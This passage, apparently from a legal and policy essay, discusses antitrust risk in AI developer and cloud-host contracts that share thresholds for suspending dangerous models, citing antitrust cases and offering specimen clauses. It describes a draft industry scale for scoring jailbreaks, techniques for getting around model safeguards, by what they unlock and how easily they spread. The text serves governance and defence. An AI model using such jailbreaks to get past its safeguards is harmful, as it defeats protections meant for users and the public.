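A claim that the restriction makes people safer might not save such a contract. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could argue that their case is different because they would be restricting a hazardous product rather than price competition, but they would risk a long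 lawsuit.

An ordinary threshold clause carries less legal risk because a developer and its cloud provider are mainly seller and distributor, and courts usually weigh the benefits of restrictions between such firms against the harm. The risk is higher when the provider also sells its own models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, or when one provider puts the same threshold into its contracts with every developer.

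The membership of a shared panel also matters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to vote down a rival plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let the antitrust claim stand. A vote by a panel of developers to suspend a newcomer's model would closely resemble that vote.

It makes sense to share the measurement but keep the decisions separate. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Two contracts could use that scale with different thresholds. The partners also want the framework to cover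 how developers should respond. That part needs more care because a common rule for withdrawing products is much closer to what the plaintiffs in *Buist* complain about.

### Specimen clauses for a chain of contracts

These clauses would go into each hosting contract for the same model. Like the others, they are untested, and a competition lawyer should review them before several rivals sign.

> **(29)** A determination covers only the checkpoint, safeguards and tools that the members tested. **(30)** Within one working day of a notice, the Custodian tells the model's other hosts about it. A host may join within three working days if it accepts the timetable. **(31)** The members' score binds the Developer and every host that could have joined. Each contract applies its own threshold to that score, and each host decides its own response. **(32)** If a public authority orders or requests a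 suspension in writing, a party that complies is not in breach, provided it suspends no more than it reasonably must. Fees for the blocked service stop, and the Developer offers the replacement model in Schedule F. **(33)** Nothing in this contract stops a party from reporting a danger to a public authority. A party that does so sends the Developer the same evidence on the same day, unless the authority forbids it. **(34)** The Custodian does not tell any host another host's threshold, prices or plans.

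If both contracts had included clause 31, Birch would have had three days to join Alder's determination. The count of 29 would then have applied to both providers, and the model would have stayed online at Birch as well. If the panel misread those two logs, both providers would now be hosting a dangerous model.
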